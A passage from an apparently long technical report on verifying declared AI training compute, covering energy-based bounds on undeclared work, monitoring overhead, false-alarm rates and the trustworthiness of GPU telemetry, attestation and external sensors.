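The value of r_min comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers measured how the energy used in ten seconds rose as the GPU performed more 8-bit operations. It is lower than the 0.786 picojoules in the first experiment because the GPU draws its overhead power regardless of how many operations it performs, so an additional operation adds only its own energy.

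The capacity limit depends on how much time the declared work leaves free. γ is the speed of the fastest format the undeclared work could use, divided by the speed of the declared format. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, twice its FP16 rate, so γ is 2 when the declared work uses FP16. β can therefore exceed 1. If the declared work takes half of the machine's time, the machine can perform as many 8-bit operations in the other half as it could perform FP16 operations in the whole period.

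| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The energy limit rises with h because every declared operation adds to the uncertainty, while the capacity limit falls because less time is free. The two limits are equal at h = 42%, where β reaches its highest value, 1.16. At 25%, the average utilisation in NVIDIA's 608 training jobs, the energy reading cannot rule out undeclared work about three times as large as the declared work.

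β is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the least favourable value of each quantity, although no real program may produce all of them at once, and it uses the published peak rates. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91. They also tested the limit directly on another A100 and found a case in which the energy reading failed to exclude undeclared work worth 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this GPU model therefore lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, if the rest of their calibration holds. Even 0.41 is too much for a verifier who wants to enforce a threshold with an energy meter alone.

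### What declarations and re-execution add

The figure of 1.16 depends on one declaration, since the verifier has to know that the declared work used FP16. A declaration can also narrow the possible explanations for a reading. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could calculate how many operations the energy would represent if the chip had been training and how many if it had been running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of either that much training or that much inference.

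The verifier can check such results by repeating part of the work on its own chips. It could rerun the training steps between two consecutive saved copies of the model, chosen at random, or rerun a sample of inference prompts. Network taps, such as the device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), could provide the records for these checks.

Re-execution also lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work takes, which replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a single figure. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the verifier's chip and the operator's, which lowers β to 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, which would lower β to about 0.3. If the verifier used another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be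 about 0.54.

The lower figures also require the verifier to know the operator's clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. Otherwise, the energy measured on the verifier's chip could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and β would stay at roughly 1. The chip could report its clock speed in a protected form, the data centre could hold the speed fixed, or an antenna might detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use.

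The next reduction in β depends on the type of undeclared work. The minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To measure useful work, the researchers converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Each operation added 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in another. If undeclared work takes at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, the lower end of the measured range, the same unexplained energy can power only a fifth as many operations, and β falls to 0.071.

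Finally, the verifier can leave out the overhead readings from a cold GPU, because a GPU that has been working throughout the period is not cold. This reduces the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and gives the lowest result, 0.059.

The table applies these figures to 10,000 A100s over 90 days, which could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FP16 operations at their peak rate. It assumes that each GPU has its own meter and that the result for one GPU holds for all of them. Each row includes the knowledge in the rows above it.

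| What the verifier knows | β | Undeclared operations the readings cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in FP16 | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| The clock speed, the data location and the energy of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Undeclared work takes at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| The GPU was not cold | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

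If only the format is known, a training run well above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations could go undetected in the energy readings. Re-execution at a known clock speed would lower the largest undetectable run to just below that threshold, but this would leave little margin for meter error.

The two lowest figures are less reliable because they assume a minimum of 2.53 picojoules for undeclared work, which a verifier cannot check. That minimum comes from two configurations of one model, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that it applies to all useful computation. Without this assumption, their best figure is 0.28, which combines re-execution with the narrower range for overhead.

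The undeclared work more plausibly uses FP16, since 8-bit integers are, according to the paper, unsuitable for training a frontier model. Assuming FP16 alone reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, and adding re-execution reduces it to 0.23. But newer chips are already used for 8-bit floating-point training, as the NVIDIA runs in the previous section show, so a verifier could not safely assume FP16 for work on those chips.

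### Accounting for chip-hours instead

Baker and colleagues also propose a simpler use for electricity meters that avoids the energy per operation altogether. The meters would show only how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier would check whether the declared work explains those hours. This is the hardware-based formula from the previous section, rearranged to give chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

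Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and the verifier assumes a utilisation of 50%. The declared work would take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the meters show 7 million, 1.4 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

The declared work may account for those hours, since it would have needed all 7 million if the chips reached only 40% utilisation. The verifier has to assume a high utilisation so that operators with efficient programs can't hide spare capacity, but this counts against honest operators whose software is slower. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed rate.

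For both this method and energy-based estimates, they expect measurements outside the chip to be most useful when a treaty can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. That share will matter more if developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

### Tests with more GPUs and an external meter

All the figures for β come from one GPU model in one cluster. Kimpson and colleagues used seven A100s but took most of the measurements on a single card. Newer chips could give worse results because some also support 4-bit formats, which would raise the capacity limit when the declared work uses 16-bit arithmetic.

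The experimenters could not control the cluster's clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz in the main experiment. They therefore had to take the effect of voltage from earlier research, and the 1.16 does not include it. An operator can normally change the clock speed, so the true range of energy per declared operation is probably wider than 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A test at several fixed clock speeds would show how much wider.

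They also read energy from the A100's built-in counter, although the method is meant for an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter, so they used the 5% tolerance for power readings on much older chips. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring tool, reports that NVIDIA's built-in sensors update their power value only about ten times per second. On the A100, each value covers only a quarter of the time since the previous one. This should matter little for a steady multiplication, but it could distort readings from a training run whose power changes within each step. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gaps.

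*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) examined the built-in sensors of more than 70 GPUs and checked their accuracy against an external meter. A similar check during the β experiments would show how much of the measured range comes from the GPU and how much from its sensor.

An external meter adds its own uncertainty because it also records losses in the power supply and the electricity used by fans, processors and network equipment. If the verifier meters a server with eight A100s and knows the power of this other equipment only to within 200 watts, that adds 25 watts per GPU to the uncertainty in the overhead. This would raise β after re-execution from 0.34 to about 0.49, even if the meter were perfect.

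A verifier who meters a whole building also has to subtract the energy used for cooling and everything else besides computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists a mix of older and newer chips as another difficulty, since older chips use more energy for the same work. Baker and colleagues also note that Meta saw its training speed for Llama 3 vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

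A test with many GPUs would show which of these errors average out. If the energy per operation differed at random by 3% from one GPU to the next, the average over 100 GPUs would typically be off by 0.3%. But a change in the data or the voltage could shift the energy per operation in the same direction on every GPU, and averaging over more GPUs would not reduce that error. The test would also need to include ordinary training, in which GPUs exchange data and wait for one another, because the published experiments measured each GPU on its own.

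Kimpson and colleagues have no formula yet for β when many GPUs share one meter. Its value depends on how the declared work is distributed among the GPUs, which a shared meter does not show. Until someone derives a formula, a verifier who wants to use their limits would need a meter for every GPU.

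## What measurement costs: slowdown, data and false alarms

A method that works on one GPU may be impractical on 100,000. Papers on monitoring mostly discuss overhead, but for methods that read counters or current, overhead is probably the smallest burden. Moving and storing the data can be a bigger burden, and investigating false alarms can be bigger still.

### Why detailed profilers slow the chip

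Nsight Compute and its predecessor, NVProf, collect detailed counters for each kernel. A GPU can record only a few of these counters at once, so the profiler runs each kernel several times and collects a different group in each pass. Before each pass, it restores the data in memory, because the kernel may have overwritten its own input. It also runs the kernels one at a time, although a GPU normally overlaps some of them.

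How much a profiler slows a program depends on how long the program's kernels run. Suppose the profiler needs ten passes, each with 20 microseconds of preparation. A kernel that normally takes 10 microseconds then takes 10 × (10 + 20), or 300 microseconds, which is 30 times as long. A kernel that normally takes one millisecond would take only about 10 times as long.

At the overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% that Rahman and Tajdari cite for WAVE, an hour of inference would take between 13 and 54 hours. The timing test in sept-usc's code for WAVE covers only inference, which it times with and without the profiler, once for a single timing counter and once for the full set. In a training run, the profiler would also delay the other GPUs, because they have to wait for the one it slows down.

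A debugging option can cause a similar delay even without a profiler. The one that cut utilisation in NVIDIA's robot project was meant to catch communication errors. Whenever the GPUs exchanged data, it made their host computers exchange extra messages to check the operation. Pedersen and colleagues report that a trace of the job contained 15,360 events in which a processor sent such a message.

### Which claims of zero overhead rest on a test

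DCGM and NVML avoid replaying kernels because they read values that the GPU already keeps. For Tensor Core activity, the GPU counts total and active cycles as it runs, and the monitor only fetches the ratio.

| Method | Reported slowdown | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nsight Compute with WAVE's counters | 1,200% to 5,300% | Timing test on inference; figure cited by Rahman and Tajdari |
| DCGM counters | None, or "negligible" | Claim by Pedersen and colleagues, without a reported test |
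| NVML, once per second | None measurable | Claim by Rahman and Tajdari, without a reported test |
| Current probe | None | Follows from the design, since no monitoring software runs on the GPU |

The claims for DCGM and NVML are plausible, but neither paper compares the speed of the same job with the monitor on and off. Rahman and Tajdari leave the question of how often a monitor can read the counters without slowing the chip to future work. "Zero overhead" is therefore still an assumption, though probably a good one at one reading per second.

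A proper test would need many runs, because training speed varies from run to run. If it varies by 1%, comparing the average of n runs with measurement to the average of n runs without it gives a typical error of 1% × √(2/n). With 32 runs in each group, the error is 0.25%, small enough to detect an overhead of about 0.5%. Detecting 0.1% takes about 800 runs in each group. Even a 0.1% overhead matters to a company with 100,000 GPUs, because it is equivalent to losing the work of 100 of them.

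The test should also include many GPUs working together. Suppose that a badly written monitor stops each of 1,000 GPUs for one millisecond per second, at random moments, and that the GPUs wait for one another 100 times per second. In each 10-millisecond interval, the monitor stops about ten of the GPUs, and the others wait about a millisecond for them. The job loses about 100 milliseconds per second, or 10%, although the loss would be only 0.1% in a test on a single GPU. Stopping all the GPUs at the same moment would avoid most of the loss.

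### Reading less often

A monitor can reduce overhead and data by taking fewer readings. This has little effect on compute accounting, which needs only the average over a long run. In the 50-minute test by Pedersen and colleagues, at a utilisation of about 55%, 95% of the errors in OFU relative to one reading every second were within 0.07 percentage points with a reading every 5 seconds and within 0.22 points with one every 30 seconds. An error of 0.22 points changes the estimated number of operations by about 0.4%.

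This fits the fluctuations of the H100's clock, whose standard deviation was 2.4% of the mean. Sampling every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gives 100 readings. If they are independent, the standard error of their average is a tenth of 2.4%, or 0.24%, which is 0.13 percentage points at a utilisation of 55%.

Sampling intervals longer than 30 seconds are riskier because DCGM averages Tensor Core activity over at most 30 seconds. A reading taken once a minute therefore leaves out at least half of that minute.

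Infrequent readings reduce the accuracy of classification more because it depends on how a signal changes. A single reading in a 30-second window can't show the pattern of training steps. Rahman and Tajdari tested many window lengths but took about one reading per second throughout, so it is unknown how their classifier would perform with one reading every 5 or 10 seconds.

Reading counters very frequently can itself cause errors. In matrix multiplication tests, Pedersen and colleagues read the GB200's counters 10,000 times per second. OFU came out about one percentage point too low even after they corrected for padding, and they suspect the rapid sampling caused this.

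Gargiulo and Kulp's current classifier lost only two percentage points of accuracy with 256 times fewer readings, but they reduced the number by discarding readings from recordings made at the full rate. A cheap recorder that samples slowly from the start needs a filter to remove faster changes, which would otherwise appear in the data as slow ones. Kimpson recorded without such a filter. He estimates that the false signal was at most 0.32% of the total variation during training, but could be up to 13 times as strong as the real signal in an idle GPU. He used idle recordings to help set his alarm threshold, so a different recorder might have given a different threshold.

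### Power readings that cover a quarter of the time

More frequent NVML readings would add little information about power, because the sensor updates its value only about ten times per second. NVIDIA's documentation also describes the standard reading on Ampere and newer GPUs as a one-second average.

A more serious problem is that the A100's power readings, as mentioned earlier, cover only a quarter of the time. *Part-time Power Measurements* found the same gap on the H100. In one experiment, an A100 repeatedly ran the same 325-millisecond program, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

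Suppose a GPU repeatedly draws 600 watts for 75 milliseconds and then 200 watts for 25. Its true average is 500 watts. If the sensor measures for only 25 milliseconds in every 100, it reports 200 watts when it always catches the low phase and 600 when it always catches part of the high phase. The timing of real training steps drifts relative to the sensor, so a long recording would contain a mixture of both readings, but a short one can be badly wrong.

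*Part-time Power Measurements* also found that the sensor's error was about 5% of the reading, or 35 watts for a GPU drawing 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gives 5 watts. The paper's measurement practices reduced the error in energy, relative to an external meter, by 35% on average. A classifier may still work despite these errors if its training data contains them too, but any error in measured energy carries over into an estimate of operations based on it.

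### How much data the readings produce

Taking nine NVML readings per second from each of 100,000 GPUs produces 900,000 readings per second, which a large company can manage. A probe that measures electrical current produces far more data per GPU. Kimpson's recorder took 199,808 samples per second at 2 bytes each, or about 35 gigabytes per day from one GPU.

The table assumes 4 bytes for each counter reading and 2 for each probe sample, without labels or compression.

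| Readings | Per GPU per day | 100,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Two OFU counters every 30 seconds | 23 kilobytes | 2.3 gigabytes |
| Nine NVML signals every second | 3.1 megabytes | 311 gigabytes |
| Current probe, 38,000 samples per second | 6.6 gigabytes | 660 terabytes |
| Current probe, 200,000 samples per second | 35 gigabytes | 3.5 petabytes |
| Current probe, 9.8 million samples per second | 1.7 terabytes | 169 petabytes |

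Sending all the samples from 100,000 of Kimpson's probes to one place would take about 320 gigabits per second. Even with a single GPU, the link from the sensor can be a bottleneck. The external meter in *Part-time Power Measurements* takes 34,000 samples per second internally, but the supplied software updates only ten times per second. The researchers' own program could transfer 5,000 samples per second.

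Processing the signal next to the probe greatly reduces the data to store. Kimpson's detector computes 25 features for a new window every second. At 4 bytes per feature, that is 100 bytes per second, about 4,000 times less than the raw signal. But a verifier who keeps only the features can't use the signal to find out what caused an alarm, or apply a better classifier to old recordings. A compromise is to keep the raw data near the probe for a week, which takes about 240 gigabytes per GPU, and to save the relevant part permanently after an alarm.

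### Why most alarms can be false

Rahman and Tajdari detected training with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. This gave a precision of 97.4% on their whole dataset, where about 54% of the windows were training. Precision falls when training is rarer, as in a data centre that mostly serves customers.

If a share s of all windows is training, precision is

precision = (s × recall) / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-positive rate)

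The table shows what happens to 10,000 windows if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If 1% of the windows contain training, three out of four flags are false. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 28 times lower, about 0.11%.

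A high alarm threshold seems better for detecting a large training run, although Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low one. A 90-day run has about 259,000 windows of 30 seconds on every GPU, so the classifier can miss many of them and still detect the run. If a stricter threshold lowered recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision would be 83% if 1% of windows were training, and the run would still produce one flag per minute on each GPU, on average. A low threshold makes more sense for a verifier looking for short jobs on a few chips.

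### Alarms from 10,000 GPUs

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs do no training, they produce 1.2 million separate 30-second windows per hour. A false-positive rate of 3.06% would mean about 36,700 of these are wrongly flagged as training.

Kimpson's monitor for declared work did much better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At the same rate, monitoring 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms per hour. If each took one person half an hour to investigate, the verifier would need nearly 570 people on duty at all times.

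Even this estimate is uncertain, because the GPU spent only 0.475 hours of that time on decode, with no false alarms. If the true rate were r alarms per hour of decode, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−0.475r), which is 5% when r is 6.3. The data can't exclude a rate of 6.3 alarms per hour on a GPU that runs decode continuously, or 63,000 per hour across 10,000 such GPUs. A classifier on the same recordings raised three alarms during decode, or 6.3 per hour.

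By the same calculation, a verifier would need about 3/r GPU-hours of honest work without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below r per GPU-hour. For a target of one false alarm per day across 10,000 GPUs, or one per 240,000 GPU-hours, the test would need about 720,000 GPU-hours. All 10,000 GPUs could provide that in three days, but a laboratory with one GPU would take 82 years.

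### Waiting for repeated flags

A monitor can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm, such as the three in five windows that Kimpson requires. If windows were independent and each had a probability p of a false flag, the probability of a false alarm from five windows would be

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 3.06%, the false-alarm rate is 0.027%, about 110 times lower than for a single window. Instead of 36,700 flags an hour, there would be about 66 alarms. The monitor would still catch practically all training, because it would overlook training only if it missed at least three windows out of five. If 1% of the work were training, precision would rise from 25% to 97%.

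Kimpson's monitor took a median of 3 seconds to raise an alarm, but a verifier looking for a large training run can wait much longer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10^23 operations per day in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.4% of the EU threshold of 10^25. A rule that requires flags in more than half of a day's windows would therefore leave plenty of time to act, but it would miss a developer who trains for only a few hours each day, unless the verifier also adds up the flags over longer periods.

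The strictness of the rule made little difference in Kimpson's own tests. Rules ranging from two flags in three windows to five in five all detected the 188 training episodes, and none caused more than two false alarms on decode or four on idle.

### Why errors on one GPU are not independent

The improvement from 25% to 97% assumes that false flags are independent of one another. In practice, a classifier often misclassifies a particular program in every window. If the 3.06% came entirely from a few inference programs that always resemble training, waiting for three flags in five windows would remove none of the false alarms.

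The current recordings contain evidence of such patterns. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. The few decode windows it flagged were each the first of a run, so restarting 10,000 GPUs after a software update might cause thousands of false flags within seconds. Consecutive windows also overlap, so their errors are correlated.

Errors in compute accounting also repeat from job to job. Pedersen and colleagues report that, among NVIDIA's 608 training jobs, the 11 that used 736 GPUs had an average gap of 3.6 percentage points between MFU and OFU, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Because the gap was nearly the same in all 11, averaging over more such jobs would not remove it.

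### Pooling GPUs

Large training runs use many GPUs, so a verifier can also require that most of the GPUs in a job be flagged. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 3.06% across 1,000 GPUs would produce about 31 false flags at a time, usually between 20 and 42. An alarm that required 100 flags would almost never be false, and real training would produce about 989 flags.

But the GPUs in a job usually run the same program, so their errors tend to coincide. If the errors on any two GPUs have a correlation of c, n GPUs provide only as much information as

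n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. For 1,000 GPUs and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 10. In the worst case the correlation is 1, and all 1,000 GPUs are wrong together.

Meters for whole buildings pool the GPUs automatically, but honest work with a rhythm like that of training can mislead them just as consistently.

Correlated errors are at least quicker to investigate. If 1,000 GPUs raise alarms for the same program, one inspection can explain them all. The 1,100 alarms per hour from 10,000 GPUs might then amount to a few cases. A verifier should therefore group alarms by job and program before sending anyone to investigate, and count false alarms per program as well as per hour.

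### A cheap check followed by a detailed one

A second check can remove many of the remaining false alarms, and it can have much higher overhead per window because it runs only on flagged windows. In the example with 1% training, the first classifier flags 402 of 10,000 windows, of which 99 are training. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the flagged training windows and wrongly confirms 5% of the other flagged windows. That leaves 94 correct flags and 15 false ones, so precision rises from 25% to 86%.

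A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another classifier that uses the same NVML readings would probably misclassify the same inference programs. Network traffic is a better choice, since gradient exchanges between nodes don't depend on how much power a program draws. Rahman and Tajdari similarly suggest adding power readings from the wall or rack.

A verifier could use Nsight Compute sparingly as a second check. Profiling one second of work takes 13 to 54 seconds, so each one-second sample delays the job by 12 to 53 seconds. If a monitor flagged 4% of 30-second windows and each flag triggered a sample, the job would slow by 1.6% to 7%. One sample per GPU per day would slow it by at most 0.06%. Samples can also be shorter, since sept-usc's code checks for a minimum model size using counters from a single decoded token. For training, a verifier would need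 a comparable test of the backward pass.

NVIDIA's robot project already worked this way, although its aim was efficiency. OFU was measured continuously on every job, and the engineers recorded a detailed trace only after OFU was lower than expected. The laboratory can also profile a few training steps at the start of a job and store the trace, which adds very little overhead to a run that lasts weeks.

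A second check can also be designed to catch training that the first one missed, but this raises the number of false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp added a test for the optimizer update to their current classifier, and it can change a verdict from "inference" to "training" but never the reverse. They set its threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their recordings of ordinary work. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the original classifier and by 2.5 points for a version that had also learned from disguised training. A rise of 2.5 points would nearly double the NVML classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

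A person has to review any alarms that remain after these checks. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation. The operator may have made a mistake in its declaration or had a legitimate reason to depart from it. If inspectors can handle ten cases a day at a site with 10,000 GPUs, the whole system must produce no more than one case per 24,000 GPU-hours. That is about 2,700 times lower than the rate implied by the single alarm in 8.8 hours.

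## Whether the readings can be trusted, and what they reveal

All the error rates so far apply only if the readings come from the chip the verifier wants to monitor. An operator whose own software reports the readings can falsify them, and making the classifier more accurate doesn't help when its input is false.

Even genuine readings can fail to reveal disguised training. In tests by Rahman and Tajdari, detection stayed high in most cases but fell to about 43% in the hardest case using telemetry. They designed both the disguises and the classifier, so the results may not hold against an outside opponent.

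### From the sensor to the verifier

A power reading starts at a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. The GPU's firmware, its built-in control software, turns the signal into a number. The driver on the host computer fetches the number, and a monitoring program sends it to the verifier. Each step needs a different protection.

| Step | What can go wrong | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The reading is inaccurate or incomplete | Comparison with an outside meter |
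| Firmware and driver | Software on the host changes the number | Tamper-resistant read path |
| Monitoring program | The operator runs a different version | Attestation |
| Network | Someone alters a message or sends an old one again | Signature and nonce |

Rahman and Tajdari call for the last three protections. For the read path, they suggest either running the monitoring code in a sealed-off area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, where other software can't reach it, or passing the readings only through firmware that the chip has checked at start-up.

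The chip signs its messages with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The verifier checks each signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message on the network. A valid signature doesn't show when the chip took the reading, so the verifier also sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip includes in the signed message. The verifier can then reject an old message because it contains the wrong nonce. The nine NVML signals produce 2,160 bytes per minute at 4 bytes per reading, so signing once a minute with a common type of 64-byte signature would add about 3%.

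Attestation lets a remote party check which software a machine has loaded. The hardware signs a measurement of the software at launch, and a chain of keys links that signature to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The measurement is typically a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. The remote party compares it with the hash of the version it approved. For a workload monitor, the hash has to cover the classifier and the code that computes its features.

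None of this makes the sensor more accurate, so the gaps in the A100's power readings would remain.

### What current chips can prove

NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, already have some of these protections. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each GPU has a built-in key that proves its identity, runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The chips also offer confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's code and data from the machine's owner. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host and rejects repeated messages.

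These features can prove which firmware a GPU runs and how its owner has configured it, but not what work it has done. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A valid report therefore doesn't show whether the GPU was later used to train a model.

Confidential computing also removes some readings a verifier might want. According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100 disables all its performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about the customer's work. OFU would probably lose the Tensor Core reading it depends on. A developer mode keeps the encryption but restores the counters, and the attestation report shows when it is on. A verifier could require developer mode, but the readings would still pass through the operator's software.

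Another difficulty is that NVIDIA designed confidential computing for customers who don't trust the owner of the machine, whereas a verifier doesn't trust the party running the work. The design assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine and shuts the host out, so a monitoring program that reads the GPU through its driver would have to run in the same virtual machine as the operator's work.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, comes closer to what a verifier needs. A program on each host sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The GPU also signs evidence of its firmware and configuration, which the service checks daily or on demand. NVIDIA offers this signed check on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper, and does not describe signing the power and utilisation readings. In an earlier announcement, NVIDIA said the service was opt-in and installed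 by the customer, so the operator decides whether to run it.

Attestation also has gaps when several GPUs work together. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer on a Blackwell system can verify a GPU's mode but cannot yet use attestation to verify the software and routing tables of the switches between GPUs. A verifier therefore cannot rely on attestation to learn which GPUs can exchange data.

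| Protection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firmware that only the manufacturer can sign | In Hopper and Blackwell chips |
| Attestation of firmware and configuration | In Hopper and Blackwell chips; Fleet Intelligence offers it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Attestation of a workload monitor | The technology exists, but the complete monitor is a proposal |
| Read path that the operator cannot alter | Proposal |
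| Continuous signed record of readings | Proposal |
| Tamper-resistant count of operations on the chip | Proposal |

### Protection from the owner of the chip

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that confidential computing is meant to stop. A cloud customer may accept that risk, but it is more serious for a verifier, because the operator has the chips in its own building and can work on them for months. Monfared and colleagues cite research in which low-cost attacks have already broken NVIDIA's protection.

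Ansari compares three designs for counting operations on the chip:

- The manufacturer could adapt the existing performance counters. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator because the counters were made for debugging.
- It could spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own lock on essential functions. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.
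- It could put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure and pass all the chip's traffic through it. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chip companies started now, it would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034.

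Ansari also argues that the hardware could be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that inspectors can see when someone has interfered with it, as in nuclear inspections. If an operator has tampered with 100 of 10,000 devices, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100, provided the tampering leaves visible traces.

### Sensors that belong to the verifier

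An operator can change what a current probe records only by changing the electrical current or interfering with the equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp see this as the main advantage over telemetry, where the operator can simply report different numbers.

The verifier then has to protect the site instead of the software. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a probe to need physical access, tamper resistance and probably continuous monitoring on site. The verifier also has to confirm that the probe is on the right cable and that no unmonitored GPUs are nearby. Seals on the cable, probe and recorder would help, as would unannounced inspections.

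| | Readings from the GPU | Verifier's current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the sensor | The operator and the chip's manufacturer | The verifier |
| What the operator can still influence | The work and, without protection, the reported numbers | The work and the physical surroundings |
| Access to the site | Not needed for each reading | Needed to install and inspect the probe |
| Protection still needed | Read path, signatures and attestation | Seals, inspections and a signed link to the verifier |

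The probe's recorder also needs to sign its data and include a nonce, because the data may travel over the operator's network. This is probably easier to arrange than for a GPU, since the verifier chooses the recorder and can install its own key. But the operator also has to trust the device, which sits inside its data centre and could record trade secrets. Both sides would want to inspect it before installation.

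### Tests that don't trust the chip

In the tests that Monfared and colleagues propose, the verifier sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer, and measures how long the GPU took. Other work on the same GPU delays the answer. Each problem contains a new random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

Three of the four tests keep the GPU calculating continuously. One is a search for a number whose hash meets a condition, as in Bitcoin mining. Another is a long series of calculations that the GPU must do in order. The third uses matrix multiplication, so it competes directly with AI work for the Tensor Cores.

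The verifier can check the multiplication without repeating it. If the GPU returns C as the product AB, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. For the 32,768 × 32,768 matrices in the experiment, the GPU performs about 7 × 10^13 operations, while five checks take about 3 × 10^10, some 2,200 times fewer. If r contains only zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes one check at most half the time, and all five at most once in 32.

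The search puzzles are slow to reveal a slowdown because the GPU solves them by trial and error, so the time per puzzle varies widely. Its standard deviation equals its mean, which gives the average of n puzzles a typical relative error of 1/√n. The verifier would need about 400 puzzles to distinguish a 10% slowdown from chance.

The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that requires reading that data in random order. If the data has moved to the host computer's memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit in the remaining memory, which pushed some of the data out and made the answer late.

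On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, the test leaves 20 gigabytes free, enough to train about 1.25 billion parameters per GPU at the 16 bytes per parameter mentioned earlier, not counting intermediate results. But the test also takes memory from legitimate inference, so it seems best suited to chips that the operator has declared idle or lightly used.

In a ten-minute comparison, the continuous tests noticeably slowed inference and used more power, while the memory test had almost no effect on speed or power. None of the tests can classify a workload by itself, because training and inference can both delay an answer. Monfared and colleagues tested only two GPU models, the T4 and the H100, and didn't set thresholds or measure false positives and false negatives. They describe the results as statistical indicators, not proof.

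### Checking readings against each other

No single reading is both detailed and fully trustworthy, so a verifier can compare several readings and look for contradictions. Suppose eight GPUs in a server report 300 watts each, or 2,400 watts in total, but an outside meter shows 7,000 watts for the server. If the other equipment uses between 1,500 and 2,500 watts, the GPUs must be drawing at least 4,500. At least one reading is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which one or what the GPUs were doing.

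A verifier can compare a declaration with a count of operations in the same way. An operator might declare that a model with 200 billion parameters processed 10 trillion tokens of inference in a month. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^24 operations. If the GPUs' counters show 9 × 10^24, the operator has to explain the difference. If they also show 4 × 10^24, the verifier can check that count against the energy used. But agreement is weak evidence on its own, because energy readings can be consistent with a lot of undeclared work, as the bound β showed.

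According to Rahman and Tajdari, an operator would have to evade monitoring of the chip, the cluster and the building at the same time. Monitoring all three helps only if the readings can't all fail for the same reason.

| Readings | What they have in common |
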